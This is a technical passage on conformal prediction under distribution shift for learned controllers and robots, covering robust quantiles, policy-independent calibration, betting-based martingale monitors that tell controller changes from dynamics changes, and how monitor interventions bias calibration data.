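Coverage depends only on the probability that a score is below the margin, so even the total variation distance is stricter than necessary. If 100 equally likely scores all rise by a tiny amount, the total variation distance is 1, but the cumulative probabilities differ by at most 0.01. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) bounds the loss of coverage by the largest such difference, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, and describes a case in which this bound yields a 90 per cent interval and the total variation bound cannot. *Wasserstein-regularized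 Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and Chen, 2025) uses the Wasserstein distance and trains the model to reduce it. On six data sets, this reduced the coverage gap to 3.2 per cent, with prediction sets 37 per cent smaller on average than those of a worst-case method.

The engineer can restore 90 per cent coverage by using a higher quantile, which is the 95 per cent quantile for a total variation distance of 0.05. If the distance is 0.1 or more, no finite margin can guarantee 90 per cent coverage, because at least a tenth of the runs may have changed and their errors could be any size.

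Other measures of shift lead to other quantiles. An f-divergence averages a convex function f of the likelihood ratio. The total variation distance is one example, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio over the new distribution, is another. If the old controller's coverage is b and the new one's is c, a KL divergence of at most ρ implies

c ln(c/b) + (1 − c) ln((1 − c)/(1 − b)) ≤ ρ.

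Setting c = 0.9 and solving for b gives the quantile to use.

| Assumed limit on the shift | Quantile for 90% coverage | Calibration runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 9 |
| Total variation 0.05 | 95% | 19 |
| KL divergence 0.05 | 96.9% | 31 |
| KL divergence 0.1 | 98.3% | 60 |
| KL divergence 1 | 99.9998% | about 570,000 |

*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) uses such enlarged quantiles to predict whether a running system will meet its specification. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) uses them to bound the states a system can reach. The first paper assumes a limit on the shift in the distribution of whole trajectories. The same limit holds for the scores, because computing a score from a trajectory cannot increase an f-divergence.

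### Where the limit comes from

Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, try to reduce the shift before bounding it. They train a generative model on data from different traffic conditions, observe a quantity such as traffic density during deployment, and generate synthetic calibration data to match. They then enlarge the quantile to cover the remaining difference between the synthetic and real data. An engineer could treat the controller's margin as another observed quantity, but the model would need to be trained on runs from controllers with similar margins.

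The assumed limit on the shift can be badly wrong. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) estimated the total variation distance between calibration and deployment scores in its case studies. Every estimate was far above the assumed limit and above 0.1, the largest value that a 90 per cent target permits. The distance exceeded the limit even for data meant to come from the calibration distribution. On such data, in one case study, ordinary conformal prediction covered 92 per cent and the robust version 41 per cent. The robust version's higher quantile cannot explain this drop, because raising the quantile of the same scores never makes the bound smaller.

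When the controller causes the shift, the problem is again circular, because the quantile depends on the assumed distance, which depends on the next controller, which depends on the quantile. Suppose α = 0.1 and the scores are known to move by at most 0.1 in total variation per unit of margin. Changing the margin by half a unit then requires the 95 per cent quantile, and changing it by a full unit is impossible. The earlier sensitivity-based margins do not have this limit, because they add an amount to the error bound without changing the quantile.

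The bound on the distance must also hold for every margin the calibration data could have produced. In the earlier example with nine scores, the new score's distribution, averaged over calibration sets, had not shifted, but coverage was only 82.4 per cent because each calibration set determined the new score.

### Calibrating for every policy at once

In *Perceive With Confidence*, Mei, Dixit and colleagues (2024) use a score that does not depend on the policy. Their four-legged robot has to cross a room full of chairs. A pre-trained vision model draws boxes around the chairs it detects, and the planner treats everything outside the boxes as free space. The boxes are sometimes too small, by an amount that depends on where the robot stands. Using larger boxes changes the planned path, so the robot sees the chairs from new positions.

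Each calibration item is a whole room. For room E, the score is the smallest amount by which the boxes must grow so that they contain all visible obstacles from every state in a fixed set S:

U(E) = max over s in S of the inflation needed at s.

This formula does not include the policy. If the rooms are drawn independently from one distribution, so are their scores, regardless of what the robot later does in them. When a new room's score is at most the conformal bound q, the inflated boxes are correct from every state in S, including whichever ones the planner chooses. This holds even if the planner uses q, so the margin can depend on the calibration data without invalidating the guarantee. Mei and colleagues use the calibration-conditional version of the guarantee, which holds with 99 per cent confidence over the draw of the calibration set.

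The bound also holds for all views at once, so the robot can combine them without the failure probabilities adding up, as they would with a separate guarantee for each view. Each inflated box contains the chair, so the chair must lie where the boxes overlap. The robot marks only this overlap as occupied, and the occupied region, which is large at first, shrinks after a few observations. Safety also requires a planner that keeps the robot in known free space and can always stop it in time.

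With a permitted failure rate of 15 per cent and 400 simulated calibration rooms, the inflation was 0.75 metres. A comparison method that averaged over states instead of taking the worst one used an inflation of 0.05 metres. Mei and colleagues then changed how strongly the planner favours paths towards the goal and measured how far the visited states diverged from the calibration states.

| Calibration | Weight on the goal | KL divergence | Runs with a missed obstacle | Collisions |
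|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over states | 1 | 2.09 | 54% | 14% |
| Average over states | 10 | 2.72 | 64% | 2% |
| Worst state | 1 | 1.48 | 0% | 0% |
| Worst state | 10 | 2.04 | 2% | 0% |

The averaged method failed its 15 per cent target by a wide margin under both planners. The larger shift led to more missed obstacles but fewer collisions, so here too the collision count is a poor measure of coverage. The divergences are also far too large for the enlarged quantiles described above. If the scores had shifted by 2.09, guaranteeing 85 per cent coverage would have required about 19 million calibration rooms.

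On the real robot, the worst-state method collided in 3 of 30 rooms and the averaged method in 15. At almost four times the speed, in 15 further rooms, the worst-state method collided in 3 (20 per cent) and the averaged method in 10. If the worst-state method's true collision rate were exactly 15 per cent, it would collide in three or more of 15 rooms about 40 per cent of the time. The calibration rooms were all simulated, so these results also depend on the simulated depth images resembling real ones.

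### What a bound for every policy costs

The guarantee reduces the free space available to the robot. Inflating the obstacle boxes by 0.73 metres on each side narrows a 1.8-metre passage to about 0.4 metres. When the chairs stood at an angle, the boxes fitted them poorly and the inflation rose to 1.10 metres. Replacing the boxes with a map of occupied points raised the success rate by 46 per cent without a collision, so a better description of the obstacles can recover some of the lost space.

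The set S must also be finite, and the guarantee covers only views from the states in it. Mei and colleagues use the states their planner builds paths from. Reducing the number of states from 2,000 to 1,050 lowered the inflation only from 0.75 to 0.71 metres, but the robot reached its goal in 47 per cent of runs instead of 90 per cent, probably because the planner had fewer paths to choose from.

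For a learned dynamics model, the same construction takes the largest model error over a whole region of states and inputs. If the true dynamics never change, this error is a fixed number, the region-wide bound of classical robust control, and there is no variation for conformal prediction to account for. The method becomes useful if the dynamics differ between deployments, for example because each drone carries a different load. The engineer could then score each calibration drone by the model's largest error on it, provided that the tests cover the whole region.

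Mei and colleagues assume that the obstacles stand still, so their positions don't depend on what the robot does. A pedestrian may step aside in response to the robot, so a score that holds for every policy would have to include the pedestrian's reaction to every path the robot might take.

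## How can a monitor tell a changed controller from changed dynamics?

When prediction errors rise during operation, the cause may be a change in the controller or in the system it controls. Suppose a drone's model error is 0.1 in slow runs and 0.5 in fast ones, and the drone flew fast in 10 per cent of the calibration runs. A bolder controller might now fly fast in 55 per cent of runs. Or the controller might be unchanged, while a damaged propeller raises the error to 0.5 in half of the slow runs. Either way, the error is 0.5 in 55 per cent of runs, so a monitor cannot distinguish the two causes from the errors alone.

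A changed controller and changed dynamics need different remedies. Under the bolder controller, the old recordings still describe the drone correctly, and the engineer can reweight them or recalibrate. If the propeller is damaged, the old recordings of slow flight are misleading, and the engineer has to repair the drone or relearn its dynamics. Reweighting by speed would not help in that case, because the drone flies as fast as before and every weight is 1.

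### Betting against exchangeability

An ordinary conformal monitor tests whether new scores are exchangeable with the calibration scores. For each new run, it computes a conformal p-value, which is the share of all scores so far that are larger than the new one. The new score itself counts as a random fraction between 0 and 1. Unusually large errors therefore give small p-values. If the scores are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

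A monitor that reacted to every p-value below 0.05 would soon raise a false alarm. A conformal test martingale instead accumulates evidence across p-values, as the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets all of it on each p-value. A bet on large errors, which produce small p-values, can multiply the wealth by 1.5 − p. Uniform p-values average 0.5, so this factor averages 1 and the bet is fair.

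Suppose the nine calibration scores are 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9, and the errors rise from the third new run onwards. For simplicity, the random fraction is always one half.

| New run | Score | Larger scores | p-value | Payoff | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 4 of 10 | 0.45 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 8 of 11 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 0 of 12 | 0.04 | 1.46 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 1 of 13 | 0.12 | 1.38 | 1.54 |
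| 5 | 1.30 | 0 of 14 | 0.04 | 1.46 | 2.26 |
| 6 | 1.15 | 2 of 15 | 0.17 | 1.33 | 3.01 |

The probability that the wealth ever reaches c is at most 1/c, however long the monitor runs (Ville's inequality). If the wealth could reach 20 with probability above 1/20, a gambler who started with 1 and quit at 20 would end up with more than 1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. An alarm set at 20 therefore has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever going off falsely. A wealth of 3 is weak evidence, because the same bound allows a fair game to reach it with probability up to 1/3.

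The sixth run has a larger error than any calibration run, but its p-value is 0.17 because the comparison now includes the third and fifth runs. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) describes this contamination as a weakness of ordinary conformal martingales. If the shift lasts, the p-values become nearly uniform again, and this bet then loses about 4 per cent per run.

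Comparing each new score only with the original nine avoids contamination but makes the p-values dependent. An unrepresentative calibration set could then make the gambler rich even if the system has not changed. Liu and colleagues therefore reduce each bet's payoff to allow for possible error in the calibration distribution. With 200 calibration runs and 95 per cent confidence, a standard allowance means that the average p-value must differ from 0.5 by more than 0.096 before the gambler profits. With nine runs, it must differ by more than 0.45, close to the maximum possible difference of 0.5.

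*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) uses the dependence between ranks instead of applying a penalty for it, because the earlier ranks determine the exact distribution of the next one. In the example, the first new score exceeds all nine calibration scores with probability 1/10. If it does, the second new score also exceeds all nine with probability 2/11. The gambler can bet against these odds.

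### Letting the weights explain the shift

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) weights each score by its likelihood ratio when computing the p-value. For the bolder drone controller, fast calibration runs have weight 5.5 and slow ones 0.5. Fast runs then make up 55 per cent of the total weight, so frequent scores of 0.5 are not surprising. With the damaged propeller, all weights are 1, so the scores remain surprising and the gambler's wealth grows.

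The resulting weighted-conformal martingale tests both whether the distribution of the outcome given the input is unchanged and whether the weights are correct, so an alarm doesn't show which assumption failed. In one simulation, a straight line could not separate the old inputs from the new ones, so the martingale raised an alarm when logistic regression estimated the weights but not when a neural network did. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (2026) offers a separate check of whether the weighted old inputs match the new ones. If weights fixed in advance pass this check and the martingale still raises an alarm, a change in the outcome given the input is the more likely explanation.

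WATCH also runs an ordinary martingale on the inputs alone. When this monitor detects a shift, a classifier begins to estimate the weights. WATCH uses the two monitors together to diagnose the shift.

| Input monitor | Weighted monitor | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | Input shift that the weights explain |
| Alarm | Alarm | Input shift too extreme for the weights |
| No alarm | Alarm | Changed outcomes for the same inputs |

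Prinster and colleagues tested this on tabular and image data. In data from a medical survey, they shifted the population towards younger, better-educated patients, whose expenses are easier to predict. After the shift, ordinary conformal intervals covered more than the 90 per cent target, but the ordinary martingale still raised an alarm. The weighted martingale did not, and the weighted intervals became narrower.

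Another experiment changed the outcomes directly and measured how many data points each monitor needed to detect the change, averaged over 200 repetitions. The comparison method tracks only how often the outcome falls outside the weighted interval.

| Data | Weighted martingale | Ordinary martingale | Tracking misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenses | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 192 | 603 |
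| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

The weights therefore add almost no delay. On mildly corrupted images, the weighted martingale raised about a third as many unnecessary alarms as the ordinary one, but it missed slightly more real shifts.

The false-alarm guarantee is narrower than Prinster and colleagues first stated. It holds only if each new data point may depend on which values occurred earlier but not on their order. They added this condition after a review of the theory with the AI model Claude Opus 5 exposed the gap. In their counterexample with three observations, the gambler can expect a profit of 8.3 per cent even though every weight is exact. Whole runs from independent starting states can meet the condition, but consecutive time steps of one run do not. WATCH also stops adding to its calibration set once weighting begins, which makes the later p-values dependent. The exact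 guarantee then requires either fresh calibration data for each test point or a calibration set large enough to represent the true distribution.

### What an alarm means in a closed loop

None of these experiments involved a controller. The diagnosis relies on the inputs staying the same when only the outcomes change, but a drone with a damaged propeller soon drifts into different states. Both monitors would then raise an alarm, and anyone using the table would wrongly conclude that the inputs were the cause.

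An engineer who knows the action probabilities of both controllers can avoid this mistake by weighting whole runs, because the physics cancels from the likelihood ratio. If the controller has not changed, every run has weight 1, wherever the damaged drone goes. An alarm then points to a change in the physics or the starting states. Weights on single states and inputs do not correct for hot motors, so a monitor that uses them could report changed dynamics when only the controller had changed.

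With deterministic controllers, whole-run weights are usually useless, so the engineer has to run the old controller again. If its new scores are exchangeable with the calibration scores, there is no sign that the system has changed. If they are not, the new controller cannot be the cause. This test needs only an ordinary martingale, but it misses changes that affect only states the old controller avoids. In those states, the engineer cannot tell from old data whether the model was always poor or the dynamics have changed.

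*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tests two monitors on a simulated aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. One monitor tracks the images and the other tracks the outputs. In each, a neural network classifies samples as old or new, and the monitor's wealth grows if the network keeps classifying them correctly. Noise from a failing camera changes only the images, and the remedy is to replace the camera. A new airport changes both the images and the outputs, and the remedy is to collect more data and retrain.

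Over 100 trials, their method took an average of 14.9 samples to detect the failing camera and 21.7 to detect the new airport, compared with 38.1 and 62.8 for a conformal martingale. A correct guess multiplies the wealth by 1.46, so reaching the alarm level of 100 takes at least 13 samples. But a new steering controller could also change the images and outputs, and both monitors could mistake it for a new airport.

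### Testing each prediction given the action

In *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) bet directly on the next state, given the current state and action. Their method does not require exchangeability, so it works on the consecutive steps of a single run. A new controller chooses different actions, but this alone cannot make a bet profitable if the model's predictions for those actions are correct.

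In their example, a robot moves along a line, and the model gives each intended move a success probability between 0.65 and 0.85. Wind raises the true probability to 0.95 for moves to the right and lowers it to 0.55 for moves to the left. When the robot tries to move right, the monitor can place a bet that multiplies its wealth by 1.1 if the move succeeds and by 0.4 if the robot slips. If the model is right, the average multiplier is at most 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995. In the wind, the monitor's wealth grows by about 4.5 per cent per move to the right and reaches 20 after about 67 such moves.

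The example also shows how a monitor can miss a real change. Slips occur in 5 per cent of moves to the right and 45 per cent of moves to the left, so if the robot moves in both directions equally often, the overall rate is 25 per cent, exactly the model's central estimate. A monitor that receives only the predicted probability of each outcome therefore misses the wind, while one that also receives the robot's position can detect it.

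Kurečka and colleagues tested their monitors on 925 combinations of environments, model errors and model types. The false alarm rate stayed below the permitted 5 per cent in every case where the model was correct. Their main monitor missed 5.0 per cent of the runs in which a monitor given the true dynamics raised an alarm, compared with 15.8 and 21.5 per cent for two earlier designs.

The method requires a finite number of states and a model that predicts probabilities, and a typical learned model f̂ does not predict them. It also tests whether the model is correct, not whether the dynamics have changed, so the monitor raises an alarm if a new controller enters states where the model was always wrong, unless the model's range of probabilities includes the true ones.

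### Signs that calibration data are out of date

A falling effective sample size is an early sign that the new controller is producing data unlike the calibration data. Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, shows that the variability of a weighted bound's coverage depends on the average squared likelihood ratio, not on its maximum. By the paper's formula, the standard deviation of coverage for a 90 per cent bound is at most 0.9/√n_eff in large samples. With an effective sample size of 100, that limit is nine percentage points, whereas the standard deviation with 100 equally weighted runs is three.

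A high effective sample size can be misleading. Suppose the old controller flies fast in one run per thousand and the new one in 90 per cent of runs. A hundred calibration runs will probably include no fast flight. Each run then has the same weight, about 0.1, so the effective sample size is 100, even though the data contain nothing about fast flight. Checking the average weight reveals the problem, because it is about 0.1 when it should be close to 1.

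The first fast run under the new controller has a weight of 900, which makes the bound infinite. An infinite bound counts as a hit, so a record of hits and misses would show no misses. WATCH therefore lowers the p-value whenever the bound is infinite, so the alarm goes off earlier. An engineer can also count how often the bound is infinite.

Fresh runs under the deployed controller measure coverage without weights. A monitor could raise an alarm at ten or more misses in 50 runs. If true coverage is 90 per cent, this happens only about 2 per cent of the time. But if coverage has fallen to 80 per cent, the monitor detects the drop only 56 per cent of the time. With 200 runs and an alarm at 29 or more misses, it detects the drop about 98 per cent of the time.

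Repeating such a test every week would eventually produce a false alarm. A monitor can instead track a gambler's wealth, which starts at 1, doubles at each miss and is multiplied by 8/9 at each hit. The bet is fair at 90 per cent coverage, but if coverage has fallen to 80 per cent, the wealth reaches 20 after about 70 runs. These tests show that the margin no longer holds, but not whether the controller or the dynamics changed.

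### When the monitor stops the run

A monitor that intervenes changes the data it later evaluates. Suppose that, without intervention, 99 runs would have scores of 0.01, 0.02, …, 0.99, so the 90 per cent bound would be 0.90. If a monitor stops every run whose error reaches 0.70, it stops 30 runs, and nobody learns how large their errors would have become.

| Treatment of stopped runs | 90% bound | Share of full runs within the bound |
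|---|---|---|
| Use the error at the stop | 0.70 | 70% |
| Leave them out | 0.63 | 63% |
| Treat their scores as infinite | infinite | 100% |

Only the last treatment is safe for a controller that will run without the monitor. It gives a finite bound if the monitor intervenes rarely enough. If the monitor stopped runs only at 0.95, it would stop five runs, and the bound would still be 0.90. If the monitor stays in place, 0.70 is a valid bound on the errors up to the stop, but it doesn't cover a backup controller that takes over afterwards.

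Early stops also hide evidence of change. If a damaged propeller doubled the largest errors, the largest recorded score would still be 0.70. The engineer should therefore monitor both the scores and how often runs stop. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that ends each episode at an alarm. Its false-alarm guarantee still holds because Ville's inequality allows a stop at any time. The engineer may also store these trajectories to improve the controller later, but they don't show what would have happened after the alarm.

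Hospitals face the same problem. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) discusses a system that predicts septic shock. If a warning leads doctors to give antibiotics, nobody can observe what would have happened without treatment. Looking only at untreated patients can be misleading because doctors treat the patients who seem most at risk. One correction weights each untreated patient by the inverse of their probability of remaining untreated.

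For a robot, this means letting some flagged runs continue in a simulator or a padded test area. If one in five flagged runs is chosen at random to continue, each run that continues counts five times. In the example, about six of the 30 would continue. If the monitor stops every flagged run, no weighting can recover the missing errors.

Stopping can also do more harm than good. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluates robot monitors by the consequences of their alarms. For two robot models, stopping and resetting whenever a monitor detected jerky motion added the equivalent of 0.056 and 0.070 resets per completed task. Using a scripted recovery instead of an immediate reset reduced this increase by a factor of 3 to 13 across the monitors tested, but the monitors were still not worthwhile overall.
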